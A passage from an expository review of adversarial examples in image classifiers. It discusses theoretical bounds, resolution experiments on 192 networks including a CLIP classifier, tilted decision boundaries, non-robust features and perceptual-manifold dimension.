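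With these values, the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee that small attacks exist. If a class fits inside a box, its maximum density U is at least one divided by the box's volume. For λ = 0.80, the theorem therefore guarantees attacks only if the mean squared change per colour value is more than about 0.25, which means changing a typical value by half of its range. Most of the attacks that worked in the experiments had a mean squared change between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

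The volume estimates are less certain. Each class of seeds has only 300 photographs, which span at most 299 directions, so a box around them would have no volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made about 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. This gave them about 30,000 images per class, barely more than the 27,648 dimensions of a 96 by 96 colour image. The researchers describe the copies as a numerical device and do not claim that they represent the class faithfully.

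With so few images per dimension, the box will be too small. By chance, the samples vary less in some directions than the distribution they come from, and a box aligned with those directions is too narrow. We calculate that with 30,000 independent samples from a Gaussian, the method would overstate λ by about 0.03 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.39 at 96 by 96. If the Gaussian had the same spread in every direction, nearly every new sample would fall outside the 96 by 96 box. The error for the seeds may be larger, because copies of 300 photographs contain less information than 30,000 independent photographs. So part of the rise in λ from 0.80 to 2.91 is probably an artefact.

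Some of the rise is probably real, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases. This criticism also doesn't affect the result about the cube theorem. For the theorem to guarantee attacks as small as those in the experiments, λ would have to be below about 0.0003. But the estimates don't reliably show how fast real classes shrink with resolution, and they don't show whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

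### Attacking the same pictures at higher resolution

Because the theorems did not settle the question, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested trained networks. They used three common image networks (MobileNet, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet) and a small classifier added to CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. They trained each design in four ways: normally, on attacked images, with JPEG-compressed inputs, and with inputs denoised by a program. Repeating this at four resolutions on three image collections produced 192 networks.

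They attacked each correctly classified image with small gradient steps until the network's answer changed. For each network, they then recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of these images. As resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, this figure fell for the most robust network in every collection, by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for generated images. Training on attacks produced the most robust network in all but one of the 12 combinations of collection and resolution.

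The mean squared change is the squared length of the attack divided by n. Since n rises from 12,288 to 480,000, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold even if the attack's length stayed constant. To separate this effect from any change in the attack's length, the table gives the published figures for several undefended networks as total Euclidean length, √(n × mean squared change).

| Network and images | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Length, 64 × 64 | Length, 400 × 400 |
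|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, seeds | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-50, food | 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| MobileNet, food | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.49 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| MobileNet, generators | 7.50 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.12 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50, generators | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.29 | 0.16 |

For CLIP on the seeds, the mean squared change falls tenfold, but the attack becomes about twice as long. The typical change to a colour value falls from about a third of a brightness step to a tenth of one. In the food collection, attacks on MobileNet stay nearly the same length, while those on ResNet-50 become more than twice as long. Attacks become shorter in total only in the generator collection, and only on some networks.

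Whether higher resolution makes attacks easier therefore depends on the measure. The change per pixel is the better guide to visibility, and by that measure all the networks in the table are easier to attack at high resolution. In Euclidean distance, however, the boundary does not generally move closer. If the higher resolution had merely repeated each pixel in a block, the change per pixel would have stayed the same and the attacks would have become 6.25 times as long. The extra detail in real photographs, or the way networks use it, must account for the smaller change per pixel.

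The CLIP results are also harder to interpret because CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so its input always has 150,528 dimensions. An attacker who can alter only a 64 by 64 version can reach only a 12,288-dimensional part of that input space. If this part were a random subspace, the shortest attack would be 3.5 times as long as an unrestricted one, by the √(n/m) rule. It is not random, so this figure is only rough, but CLIP may seem more robust at low resolution partly because the attacker has fewer directions to choose from.

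Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. They extended the cube theorem to show that the extra length this requires has an upper bound that does not depend on n. The bound is 0.86 if the target label covers at least a tenth of the cube. The extended theorem still assumes a limit on the density of each class, so it applies to their images no better than the original does. In the experiments, targeted attacks on the most robust networks were on average less than twice as long as untargeted ones at every resolution. The difference in mean squared change between the two kinds of attack shrank as resolution increased in all three collections. The ratio fell for seeds and food but ended slightly higher than it began for generated images.

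### Explanations that place the cause in the network

When a class is localised, a network can put its boundary too close to the class without making more errors on ordinary images. Suppose two classes have centres 1 apart in one direction, with little variation around them, and no image varies by more than 0.001 in a second, perpendicular direction. A classifier could use the first coordinate alone, and its boundary would then be 0.5 from each centre. It could also add ten times the second coordinate to the first. This changes the total by at most 0.01, so the classifier still labels every image correctly, but its boundary is now only 0.05 from each centre, and an attacker can cross it by moving an image mostly in the second direction, where ordinary images barely vary.

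Tanay and Griffin proposed an explanation of this kind in 2016, in which the boundary tilts towards the data along directions where the data hardly vary. This explanation doesn't require the data to be concentrated or the classes to be close together. It also fits the result of Prescott and colleagues, because a tilted boundary can make an accurate classifier fragile even when the data allow a robust one.

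In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. The overall brightness of Fawzi and colleagues' artificial line images is one example. Training only for accuracy does not penalize a network for using such a pattern, even if people can't see it.

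Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by attacking training images and relabelling each one with the wrong class the attack had produced. They then trained a new network on these images. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network classified many ordinary test images correctly. The attacks must therefore have contained some information about the classes.

The experiment is also compatible with tilted boundaries, so it does not show that everything in an attack is informative. In the tilted two-ball classifier, the attack direction combines the true direction with a useless one. A new classifier trained on relabelled attacks could learn that mixed direction and be nearly as accurate as the first.

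Salvatore and colleagues looked for the cause in a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which they define as all the images, natural or not, that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9. To sample an image from the manifold for "cat", they start from random static and follow the gradient until the network's probability for "cat" exceeds 0.9.

They then measure how many directions the samples spread over. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is the total variance squared, divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal components. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

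The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP's ratio was above 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a caption of random letters. The samples from these networks look like static to a person.

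Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They suggest that each class fills so much of the space that any image is close to every class. If so, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds that are lower in dimension and further from random images. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust ones, still far above the 10 or so for photographs. A few samples from these networks looked like real horses, dogs or deer, but only for classes with some of the lowest ratios, about 80 to 140 in one network.

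The two predictions are not independent, because the samples start as random static. Static varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is 3,072. If a short step is enough to make the network confident, the samples remain almost pure static and their ratio stays near 3,072, whatever the shape of the perceptual manifold. A high ratio therefore partly reflects how close the manifold is to random images. The fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 may also affect the comparison between networks. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about real photographs, but robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident, so they may need a larger change to pass the threshold.

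High dimension does not always make a classifier fragile. For example, a classifier can separate nearly black from nearly white 32 by 32 images by their average brightness. Each class's region fills half of the cube and extends in all 3,072 dimensions, but changing the answer for a black image takes a step of 27.7. Salvatore and colleagues' argument is more plausible when there are many classes and none can fill much of the space without coming close to images of the others.

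Their simplified model explains the direction of the trend but not the length of real attacks. It represents a perceptual manifold as a filled ellipsoid at a random position. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still several times the length of most successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks.

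Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't be the whole explanation, because robust networks compress the entire perceptual manifold rather than just ignoring certain features. But ignoring those features could cause the compression. If a network no longer responds to faint patterns, random static needs a larger and more recognisable change before the network becomes confident, and the resulting samples will vary in fewer ways.

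None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its perceptual manifolds, so the comparison can't show whether lower dimension makes a network robust or whether training for robustness causes both. A more direct test would train a network to have smaller perceptual manifolds without showing it any attacks, then measure how long an attack has to be to fool it.
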